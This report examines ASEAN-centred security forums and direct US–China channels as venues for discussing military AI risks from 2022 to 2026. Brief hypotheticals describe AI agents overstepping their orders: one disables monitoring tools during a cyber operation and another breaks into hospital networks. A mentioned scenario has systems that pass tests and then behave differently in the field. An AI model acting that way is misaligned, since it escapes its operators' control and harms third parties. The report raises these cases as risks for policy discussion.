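# ASEAN-centred security forums as venues for US–China discussion of military AI

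## The forums, who runs them, and the military AI risks at issue

Four annual meetings in Asia bring American and Chinese officials together to talk about security. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) convenes three of them: the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting-Plus (ADMM-Plus), the East Asia Summit (EAS) and the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF). The fourth is the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference in Singapore organised by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank. It is not an ASEAN body, although ASEAN's defence ministers attend.

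Military AI means the use of AI by armed forces, for example in command decisions, target identification, uncrewed vehicles and cyber operations. The United States and China each have reason to worry about how the other's systems will behave in a crisis, and direct talks are the natural place to raise this. When those talks stall, ASEAN-centred meetings still bring the two sides together. Whether these meetings can host a serious discussion of military AI depends a good deal on procedure, such as who issues the invitations and who may add an item to the agenda.

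### Consensus and the rotating chair

ASEAN has eleven members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam (ASEAN, 2026). The *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (ASEAN, 2007) bases decisions on "consultation and consensus". In practice, members talk until no government objects, soften the wording until the objector can accept it, or drop the matter. If consensus fails, the charter lets the summit of ASEAN leaders choose another way to decide, but the same eleven governments are represented there.

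The ASEAN chair rotates every calendar year in alphabetical order of the members' English names. Malaysia held it in 2025, the Philippines holds it in 2026 after Myanmar was skipped, and Singapore follows in 2027. The chair country presides over the summit and most of the ministers' meetings, consults the other members and speaks for ASEAN to outsiders. It cannot decide anything alone, so a chair that cares about military AI has about a year to persuade the ten other governments.

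The charter also makes ASEAN "the primary driving force" in the regional arrangements it starts. Diplomats call this ASEAN centrality. In practice, the United States and China take part in these meetings, but ASEAN controls the agenda.

### The defence ministers' meeting and its working groups

The ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) dates from 2006 and admits only ASEAN members. In 2025 the ADMM, rather than the larger ADMM-Plus, issued a statement on military AI. The ADMM-Plus adds the defence ministers of eight partners: Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Russia and the United States (ASEAN, 2026). It first met in Hanoi in October 2010 and has met every year since 2017. Japan's Ministry of Defense's *ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting-Plus (ADMM-Plus)* describes it as the only official framework for defence ministers' meetings in the Asia-Pacific. The chair country's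 defence minister presides. AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026) reports that Gilberto Teodoro of the Philippines handed the role to Singapore's Chan Chun Sing on 29 October 2026, at the close of the meeting in Cebu.

If the United States wanted the ADMM-Plus to take up AI in uncrewed vessels, it would follow the procedure in a concept paper issued by ASEAN (2021). It would give its proposal to its country coordinator, the ASEAN state whose turn it is to manage relations with the United States. The coordinator would pass the proposal to the ADMM chair, who would put it before a working group of ASEAN defence officials. The coordinator would introduce it there and could add its own view. The working group would then send a recommendation to the senior officials, who would send theirs to the ministers.

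The paper requires ASEAN states to consider every new ADMM-Plus initiative among themselves before it goes to the parallel committees that include the partners. China's formal chance to object would come late, but an ASEAN government that expects a Chinese objection can stop the proposal much earlier, and people outside the meeting might never learn of it.

The route can be quick, at least when an ASEAN member makes the proposal. The ADMM-Plus group on cyber security took about six months to go from suggestion to approval. According to The Diplomat (2016), the Philippine defence secretary, Voltaire Gazmin, suggested it in November 2015, officials discussed it in February, and ASEAN's ministers adopted a Philippine concept paper on 25 May 2016.

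The ADMM-Plus ministers can adopt a joint statement at their yearly meeting. In the statement they adopted in Kuala Lumpur (ADMM-Plus, 2025), they promised practical cooperation through "flexible, voluntary, nonbinding" contributions but did not mention AI.

Most of the practical work happens in seven Experts' Working Groups, standing bodies of officials and officers that each cover one subject. The ministers began in 2010 with maritime security, counter-terrorism, disaster relief, peacekeeping and military medicine, and later added mine clearance and cyber security. One ASEAN state and one partner co-chair each group for a three-year cycle. For example, the Philippines and Japan co-chair the maritime security group until 2027, according to Manila Bulletin's *PH picked as chair of ADMM-Plus working group on maritime security* (2023). Radyo Pilipinas' *ADSOM-Plus Working Group Reviews Progress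 on Defense Initiatives* (2026) reports that defence officials from ASEAN and the partners were reviewing the co-chairs for 2027 to 2030 at a video meeting in June 2026.

The groups mostly produce exercises, seminars and reference material. The cyber security group has compiled a directory of contact points and a glossary of cyber terms. Shared definitions matter because two militaries that mean different things by "autonomous" will have trouble agreeing on any limit to autonomy.

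### The summit and the foreign ministers' forum

The East Asia Summit is a meeting of presidents and prime ministers from the same nineteen countries that take part in the ADMM-Plus. It began in 2005, and the United States and Russia joined in 2011. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), in *East Asia Summit (EAS)*, calls it the only leader-led forum at which all the key Indo-Pacific partners meet. The leaders do not always attend. The summit's own meeting records show that the US vice-president took the president's place in 2018 and 2023, and the national security adviser did so in 2019.

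The leader of ASEAN's chair country presides over the East Asia Summit, and foreign ministries prepare the meeting. *EAS Participating Countries*, the summit's directory of the ministers and senior officials responsible, lists only foreign ministries or their equivalents. An item on military AI would therefore have to go through diplomats who may know little about the systems, but it would fit under "Peace and security", one of the summit's sixteen streams of work. The summit usually produces a chairman's statement, and the leaders have also adopted declarations on particular anniversaries and themes.

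The ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF), which dates from 1994, has a wider membership. It brings together foreign ministers, with the ASEAN chair presiding, and includes Canada, the European Union, Bangladesh and Pakistan as well as the nineteen. The chair's statement released after the July 2026 meeting in Manila records the admission of the United Kingdom as the 28th participant (ASEAN, 2026). Between the yearly meetings, officials gather in five "inter-sessional meetings" on disaster relief, counter-terrorism and transnational crime, maritime security, non-proliferation and disarmament, and the security of information technology. New proposals start in those meetings and go through a support group to senior officials. Defence officials have their own dialogue and conference within the ARF, and held both by video in 2026.

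The Manila statement mentions AI only in its paragraph on information technology, as one source of new challenges, and does not address AI in weapons. The ASEAN Regional Forum's plan for 2026 to 2036 is based on consensus and voluntary participation, like nearly everything else in the ASEAN system.

### The Shangri-La Dialogue

None of these rules apply to the Shangri-La Dialogue, which the IISS founded in 2002 and runs with generous support from Singapore's government. The Strategist's *The Shangri-La dialogues* (2023), by a journalist who had covered most of them, notes that the event needs no consensus or final communiqué. Ministers give speeches, take questions in public and quite often disagree openly. Usually, the American defence secretary speaks first on Saturday and the Chinese defence minister, if one attends, speaks first on Sunday.

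The Shangri-La Dialogue draws high-ranking officials. *Singapore To Host 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Defence, announced delegates from 44 countries for the 2026 dialogue, including 54 at ministerial level and more than 42 defence chiefs and senior defence officials. Academics also attend, which ADMM-Plus ministers' sessions would not routinely allow.

The IISS sets the programme. Each January it also holds a smaller, off-the-record Sherpa Meeting of officials and academics, which does much to shape the agenda, according to the website InDiplomacy. The 2026 programme, which the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2026) reproduced, included an opening session on American strategy, an invitation-only ministerial roundtable, and a separate lunch for IISS sponsors.

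ASEAN's chair has no authority over the Shangri-La Dialogue's programme, and a speech made there commits no ASEAN body to anything. People understandably confuse the dialogue with ASEAN's meetings because Singapore is an ASEAN member, its defence minister hosts the roundtables, and in 2026 he and his Philippine counterpart planned a breakfast there for ASEAN's defence ministers. The Strategist also partly credits the dialogue with prompting those ministers to start meeting in 2006.

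### What a forum can offer two rivals

The simplest use of a forum is for sideline meetings, where two delegations attending the larger event talk separately. Neither minister has to visit the other's capital or explain the timing of a visit. The Shangri-La Dialogue is very good for this, and the IISS counted 121 bilateral meetings there in 2023. ASEAN's forums also host such meetings. Simon (2013), in *The ASEAN Regional Forum*, observed that high-level consultations take place informally around the ARF's one-day session.

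ASEAN limits the meetings that its own defence ministers hold with a single partner. At most two such meetings can take place on the margins of any one gathering, with no official record or follow-up. These limits do not apply to talks between the American and Chinese ministers, which the two governments arrange themselves. They can also cancel the talks, and the forum cannot stop them.

A forum can also produce a text that all its members adopt, though the Shangri-La Dialogue does not. A chair's statement is the chair's account of a meeting, while a joint statement or declaration carries the agreement of every government present, and other governments can quote it to them later. Washington, Beijing, Moscow, New Delhi and all of ASEAN would have to accept any sentence on military AI in an ADMM-Plus joint statement, which would dilute the wording. Simon thought that the ARF mostly let governments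 express a consensus they had already reached. If that holds for military AI, a text would more often record an understanding between the United States and China than create one.

Working-level contact continues between ministers' meetings and is perhaps more useful, because participants work more closely with the equipment and procedures than ministers do and their meetings attract less media coverage. Aviation & Defence Universe's *Meeting of 16th ADMM-Plus EWG on Counter Terrorism* listed China and the United States among the delegations due in New Delhi in January 2026 to plan an exercise. In the ARF, the United States co-chaired the maritime security meeting in April 2026, and China will take turns in that role before 2029.

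In 2017, ASEAN's defence ministries launched the ASEAN Direct Communications Infrastructure, a system of secure voice and fax links among themselves. In a paper opening the system to the eight partners, ASEAN (2019) added that two partners may set up a link with each other by bilateral agreement, and offered the system as a "neutral solution" where they have no secure line of their own. In principle, the United States and China could therefore run a crisis line on ASEAN's model if both wanted one.

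### Four risks that the two militaries might discuss

AI in nuclear command is the most serious subject and the hardest to raise in front of seventeen other delegations. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would start a war with five missiles and correctly reported a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. An AI system in Petrov's place might have passed the warning up the chain of command, and one that advised him with great confidence might have led him to do so. The United States and China could discuss which steps between a warning and a launch must stay with a person. No Experts' Working Group covers nuclear weapons, and the closest existing venue is the ARF's meeting on non-proliferation, so a private meeting on the sidelines seems more plausible.

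Close encounters between uncrewed systems are a more everyday problem. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea while the American ship operating it was nearby, and China returned it five days later. The glider was unarmed, and the crews on the scene could talk by radio. If two armed drones met in the same waters, the software on each might classify the other's turn as an attack, and there might be nobody within reach to hail. The maritime security group could take up this problem with little change to its remit.

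AI-run cyber operations are dangerous because they may go further than anyone ordered. For example, an AI agent told to copy files from a port's logistics network might find a connection to a military network, follow it, and disable the monitoring tools that could expose it. Its operators wanted espionage, but the defenders would see what looks like preparation for an attack and could not tell whether a commander had chosen it. A contact directory like the one the ADMM-Plus cyber group already keeps would help, provided that someone answers when the defenders call and the defenders believe the answer.

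Faster decisions make each of these problems worse, because they leave less time to correct a mistake. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew thought that a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's own combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing. Seven minutes was not enough time for them to correct the error. AI might give such a crew better information, but it might also cut the seven minutes to one, and an adversary with similar tools would feel pressure to match that speed. The subject is relevant to every existing working group but none is responsible for it, and a general text from the ministers may be the most that a forum could produce.

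### Four questions for every case

It matters whether officials with authority attend these forums, because a minister can commit a government, while a scholar from a military academy can at best take a message home. Ho (2026), in *The Shangri-La Dialogue at 23*, called the Chinese defence minister's absence that year a lost opportunity for China. It was also a lost opportunity for anyone who hoped to talk to the minister about AI.

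Mothership's *No more 'freeloading', China's delegation, war in an AI age* (2026) made AI in war one of its headline themes from the same dialogue. But press coverage of a theme raised on stage does not show that military AI is on the agenda, in the sense that two governments have agreed to discuss it and sent officials to prepare.

A forum that works only while direct channels between the United States and China are working adds little, since the two governments could use those channels instead. The years when they were barely speaking show most clearly whether a forum can keep them in contact.

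A second meeting with a date, a named contact or a changed procedure would be much stronger evidence of follow-up from a forum discussion than a sentence welcoming further dialogue.

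## What the United States and China have discussed about military AI without ASEAN

By late 2026 the United States and China had a government dialogue on AI, a working group on military crises and plans for a line to report AI incidents. They do not need ASEAN in order to talk, but their direct channels are easily interrupted. Since 2022 Beijing has closed several of them over Taiwan, and the AI dialogue lapsed for more than a year because nobody scheduled its next meeting. Meetings between the two presidents have usually restored them.

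Even when all the US–China channels are open, finance and trade officials lead the talks on AI, and the defence officials who meet about crises have not reported discussing it.

### The military channels, 2022 to 2024

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Three days later China's foreign ministry cancelled a planned call between theatre commanders, the officers who direct each side's forces in the region. It also cancelled the Defence Policy Coordination Talks, a yearly meeting of senior defence officials, and meetings where naval and air officers reviewed unsafe encounters.

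None of these channels dealt with AI. But if serving officers from the two countries ever discussed how an armed drone should behave near the other side's ships, they would probably do so in a meeting of this kind.

Some contact survived, and the defence ministers met in Cambodia in November 2022 on the sidelines of the ADMM-Plus. But when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the ministers, and China declined even though the telephone link was working. Designers of an alert line for AI accidents need to account for such refusals, because the line would matter most when one government is furious with the other.

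The two sides also disagree about what military contact is for. American officials tend to describe it as a safety measure that both countries should keep up, especially when relations are bad. Chinese officials tend to treat it as a product of good relations and suspend it to show displeasure.

The break lasted fifteen months, until Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed to restore the channels. The two countries' top military officers spoke by video in December, and the defence policy talks resumed in Washington in January 2024.

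Biden and Xi also agreed at Woodside that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. The presidents did not announce a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, though some press reports had predicted one.

### Geneva and Lima in 2024

The United States and China opened their AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry director-general led the Chinese one. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the delegations discussed the technology's risks, global governance and each side's other concerns. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement.

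Six months later, Biden and Xi went further than their officials had. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and said both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published this in closely matching words, which makes it their firmest agreement on military AI.

The Lima sentence is also quite narrow. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the steps that inform it, whereas American policy since 2022 has required a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. If an AI system repeated the false alarm of 1983, and a president believed it and ordered a launch, neither government would have broken the Lima commitment, because a human would still have made the decision.

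Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, treat the Lima understanding as a starting point that needs further development. In one of the essays, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, from deployment to decision, and identifying the risk at each. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and would instead look for red lines that both sides could accept.

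After the two presidents agreed on a principle in Lima, nobody had the job of working out what it meant. The United States and China had held one round of talks on nuclear arms control, in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The officials who might have done this work were therefore not meeting when the presidents agreed.

### The standstill of 2025

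The Geneva dialogue never had a second round. According to Fudan University, the meeting dropped off the agenda after the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, and the dialogue stalled. The change of president cannot be the whole explanation, because eight months had already passed under Biden without another session. Taiwan played no obvious part either. The dialogue had no fixed schedule or permanent staff, and it seems to have simply lapsed.

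President Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, during a trade war. Sun notes that both sides said afterwards they would pursue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI, but they did not set up a meeting to do so.

US and Chinese defence officials were in touch again by December 2025. The U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) records that Alvaro Smith, the deputy assistant secretary responsible for China, met Major General Ye Jiang in Washington on 15 and 16 December for the nineteenth round. Smith supported a wider range of contacts between the two militaries to help prevent clashes and de-escalate any that occur, and described American interests in the region as significant but "scoped and reasonable".

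The Department's account of the talks did not mention AI. Official accounts of such meetings are short and selective, so the subject may have come up, but neither government announced it. The Department presented the talks as a follow-up to a meeting between the two defence ministers on the sidelines of the ADMM-Plus six weeks earlier. This is some evidence that a forum can support direct talks, though these talks are supposed to happen every year anyway.

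### The dialogue agreed in Beijing

Just before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Wang (2026) reported in *Could military AI use be on the agenda* that the United States was using AI more extensively in its war with Iran than in any earlier war. One of its tools was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers data from many sources and recommends possible operations. Chinese analysts told Wang that the presidents might discuss channels for military AI risks and perhaps build on the Lima understanding.

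China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Beijing had given no time frame and Washington had so far issued no similar statement. Trump told reporters that the two had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails".

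Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would draw up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful AI models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. Fudan University interprets this as a way to shift the conversation from military competition to a threat both governments share. That threat is easier to discuss because neither government has to reveal anything about its own weapons, but this leaves out what the two militaries might do to each other.

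Finance ministers do not normally handle AI safety, but Fudan University gives two reasons for Bessent's role. David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, had moved to an advisory post in March 2026, and Bessent already led the trade negotiations, where the two teams had been discussing AI before the summit. The governments used the trade talks to discuss AI because these were their busiest working channel.

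That affects what the dialogue is likely to cover. The summit also created a Board of Trade to negotiate tariffs on "non-sensitive goods", and CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* observed that this wording seemed to leave military technology and AI itself "outside the room". The AI dialogue is separate from the board, but people with much the same responsibilities run both.

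### First meeting and incident channel

China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, in the United States. The ministry's statement, carried in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), placed the meeting under the trade mechanism but did not describe what was discussed. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart, leads China's side of that mechanism.

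Xi was in Washington that week for a state visit. At the end of it, the White House said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would hold the next exchange by November. They had also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported both points in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

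The two governments use different names for the subject. According to the White House, the presidents agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua continued to use "artificial intelligence". The difference is unlikely to cause misunderstanding, but it suggests that an agreement on vocabulary can mean different things to the two governments.

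The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but its terms still lack detail. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House did not define an incident. By mid-November, Bessent had said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

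The channel would be harder to use for a military accident than for a civilian one. If a Chinese company lost track of an AI agent and the agent started breaking into American hospital networks, Beijing could warn Washington that nobody had ordered it. If the agent belonged to the Chinese military and had gone too far on a spying mission, a warning might prevent a war, but Beijing would also be admitting to the mission. Officials would want to agree in advance on whether the channel covers such cases and what the receiving side promises in return for the warning, and they would need people from the armed forces to take part in those talks.

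Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### The parallel military talks

Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported that, in a separate item from the September summit, the two armed forces would sign "as soon as possible" a memorandum of understanding on preventing crises and communicating during them. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement gave few details, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

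The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November 2026 in Washington. Cynthia Carras led for the Pentagon and Senior Colonel Wang Wei for the People's Liberation Army. They discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly in a crisis, according to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defence ministry, in a statement printed in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), described an exchange on avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation.

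Neither ministry mentioned AI or reported that anyone had signed the memorandum. The omission of AI is a little odd, because the two governments had agreed only weeks earlier to warn each other about AI incidents, and a working group on crisis communication would be a sensible place to discuss how such a warning would reach a commander. The most likely explanation is that the Treasury and China's trade officials run the AI dialogue, while the defence ministries run the crisis talks. Neither government has publicly connected the two.

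### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent had set out the plan nine days earlier in a speech in New York. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quoted him as saying the meeting would advance the new dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

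After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in an interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the first time anyone in either government has described the presidents as agreeing on military AI beyond nuclear weapons and a general promise of responsibility. If the agreement holds, it goes well beyond the one reached in Lima.

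One reason for caution is that Bessent gave two very different versions of the rule in the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Many warships carry a gun such as the American Phalanx, which can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically because a sailor would be too slow. A rule about any decision would probably forbid that, while a rule about major operations would not apply to it.

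"Involved" is a loose word too. An officer who approves a list of eighty targets in two minutes, on a computer's recommendation, is involved.

The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua did not report an agreement about military decisions. Beijing may have agreed but preferred not to publicise it, or Bessent may have described a friendly exchange as a commitment. There was no such doubt after Lima, because both governments published the same point. More than a week after Shenzhen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

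It is also unclear whether officials met for the November round of the dialogue. Bessent and Xinhua described what the presidents discussed, but neither mentioned a separate session. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

At the same APEC summit, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States will evidently make promises about AI to China that it does not want to make to a larger group. This is awkward for the ADMM-Plus, because a non-binding sentence on human control that Trump could accept from Xi in private might look like global governance once seventeen other countries had adopted it.

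The two presidents can discuss military AI directly, at least while relations are good. But all the progress since May 2026 has come during a thaw, helped by three meetings between the presidents in a single year. The AI dialogue has not yet faced a crisis over Taiwan like those in which the military channels broke down in 2022 and the nuclear talks in 2024.

### The scholars' channel

One dialogue continued even when US–China relations were bad. Since October 2019, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run a dialogue on AI and international security. It is a Track 2 dialogue, in which scholars and former officials take part without speaking for their governments. By June 2026 it had met fourteen times. Xiao and colleagues, who belong to the CISS project, add that the two teams have published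 three reports on AI terminology.

The thirteenth round took place in Dubai on 15 and 16 November 2025, while the government dialogue was stalled. More than thirty people attended. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) names Da Wei, the centre's director, and Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden.

They mainly discussed a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers, which they tested against specific scenarios. The bottom tier could include software that predicts when a truck will need new tyres, and the top tier anything that feeds into a nuclear launch decision. Two rival governments might then agree on rules for the top tier without first settling the rest. They would still have to agree on where each system belongs, and each would be tempted to rank its own systems low.

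The participants also worked on what "loss of control" means. To an AI researcher, it usually means a system is pursuing something its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. A military officer might take it to mean a broken radio link to a drone, and a diplomat might think of a crisis that escalates against everyone's wishes. If China reported on the new incident channel that it had lost control of a system, the American reading the message would need to know which of these had happened, because the right response would differ.

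Two scenario exercises followed. One dealt with non-state actors who threaten national security, which became Bessent's theme six months later. The other dealt with AI systems that behave inconsistently, for example by passing every test and then acting differently in the field. The group also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, starting from the Lima understanding. It covered military questions more broadly than either government has reported doing in its own talks.

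CISS did not publish the tiers or definitions that the Dubai group discussed, and the dialogue's influence on governments is hard to measure. Before the May 2026 summit, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, had called for better communication about major AI incidents and for joint discussion of how to test models. By November the two governments had agreed to the first, and Bessent expected the second. This is not enough to credit the scholars, because the United States had its own reasons for proposing an alert system. But specialists on both sides already knew the ideas when officials took them up.

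Xiao also wanted the two countries to explore confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber operations, meaning voluntary steps that lower the risk of either side misreading the other. Neither government has announced any such measures.

Some of the reluctance is Chinese. On military questions, Sun advises the two governments to deepen the principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". Sun argues that strategic trust is low and that neither side can easily verify what the other has done. Sun wants retired officers and scholars to do the preparatory work, and other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, to adopt the Lima principle. Britain and France made a similar joint commitment with the United States in 2022, so Russia's adoption would matter most.

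### What each government has accepted elsewhere

Since 2023, other governments have asked both countries to support legally non-binding texts on military AI. Some came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, and others from the UN General Assembly.

| Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 governments | Endorsed | Endorsed |
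| US political declaration on military AI, 2023 | More than 50 governments | Author | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining | For | Abstained |
| REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 governments | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on AI in the military domain, December 2024 | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstaining | For | For |
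| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 governments attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The United States has changed its position more than China has. The Biden administration wanted to lead on military AI and launched its political declaration at the first REAIM summit. The declaration asks governments to review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An early draft included human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed this before publishing the final version in November 2023. In 2025 the Trump administration voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons that was much like one the Biden administration had supported.

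China has been steadier and more guarded. It accepts general language about responsible use, but does not join texts written by Washington and abstains on resolutions that could lead to rules on autonomous weapons. Chinese diplomats say such rules should be negotiated in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions there require consensus, so China can block any proposal it opposes.

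Both governments are much more willing to cooperate on civilian AI than on military AI. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI skills, both without a vote. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution. Both resolutions expressly excluded military uses.

Both countries have supported only two texts in the table, the call to action from The Hague and the UN resolution of December 2024. Both texts are general, and the United States accepted them under Biden. An ASEAN chair who wanted a joint statement on military AI from the ADMM-Plus could borrow their language and remind both delegations that their governments had once accepted it. The refusals at A Coruña suggest that it would be hard to get both countries to agree to anything more detailed.

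China also has its own forum, the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing run by institutes close to the Chinese military. AI has been on its programme for years. At the 2018 meeting, Zeng Yi, an executive at the Chinese arms maker Norinco, predicted that future battlefields would have no people fighting on them. The Americans tend to regard the forum as hostile ground, much as the Chinese regard the Shangri-La Dialogue, which is a drawback for talks between the two. The Pentagon sends officials well below the rank of minister. Carras led its delegation in October 2023, when China had still not restored the military channels.

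## The Shangri-La Dialogue, 2022 to 2026

The United States sent its defence secretary to all five Shangri-La Dialogues between 2022 and 2026. China sent its defence minister to the first three, and officers from its National Defense University led the delegation to the other two. The ministers held talks twice, in 2022 and 2024, and neither government reported that they had discussed AI. Officers from both countries have spoken about military AI from the conference stage, but in different years.

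| Year | Head of US delegation | Head of Chinese delegation | Did the ministers meet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Lloyd Austin, defence secretary | General Wei Fenghe, defence minister | Yes, for just under an hour |
| 2023 | Lloyd Austin | General Li Shangfu, defence minister | No, China refused |
| 2024 | Lloyd Austin | Admiral Dong Jun, defence minister | Yes, for about 75 minutes |
| 2025 | Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | Rear Admiral Hu Gangfeng, vice-president of the university | No, Dong stayed away |
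| 2026 | Pete Hegseth | Major General Meng Xiangqing, professor at the university | No, Dong stayed away |

### Two meetings and a refusal

The dialogue was not held in 2020 or 2021, according to CCTV+'s *Singapore-Shangri-La Dialogue/Stability/Chinese Expert* (2026). When it resumed in 2022, Austin and Wei met there on 10 June and talked for about an hour, twice as long as planned. They spent much of the time on Taiwan, and Austin asked for better ways to communicate in a crisis. Eight weeks later, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China closed several military channels.

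Those channels were still closed at the time of the 2023 dialogue, and the balloon incident had made relations worse. The Pentagon asked in early May for a meeting between Austin and Li, and China turned it down a few days before the conference. The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 for buying Russian fighters and missiles, and Beijing wanted Washington to lift the sanctions first. Washington replied that they did not prevent the two from meeting officially.

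Austin and Li shook hands at the opening dinner but did not hold talks. The next day, while both defence ministers were at the conference, a Chinese warship cut across the bow of the American destroyer *Chung-Hoon* in the Taiwan Strait at about 140 metres.

Some contact continued. Reuters reported at the time that intelligence chiefs from about two dozen countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore that weekend. Nobody announced the meeting, so perhaps neither government had to worry about how it would look.

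By 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to restore the military channels, and Austin and Dong met in person, which IISS (2024) recorded as the first such meeting between the two countries' defence ministers in 18 months. They agreed that theatre commanders would speak by telephone in the coming months. On 10 September Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, spoke by video to General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theatre Command. No other meeting at these five dialogues had such a clear result, although the presidents had already agreed in principle to resume such calls.

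The ministers do not seem to have discussed AI, even though the Geneva talks had taken place only seventeen days earlier.

In their speeches that weekend, Austin and Dong restated the old disagreement over what military contact is for. Austin told the conference that dialogue "is not a reward" but a necessity. Dong said China was open to exchanges if the two sides met halfway.

The ministers met at the dialogue when direct channels were open or reopening, and China refused to meet when those channels were closed. Its refusal in 2023 suggests that a conference may not be able to replace them.

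### Why the minister stopped coming

Hegseth first attended in 2025 and pointed out Dong's absence. He said, "We are here this morning, and somebody else isn't," and in the same speech called China a potentially imminent threat, according to eNCA's *Pentagon chief says US seeks 'stable equilibrium' with China in Asia* (2026).

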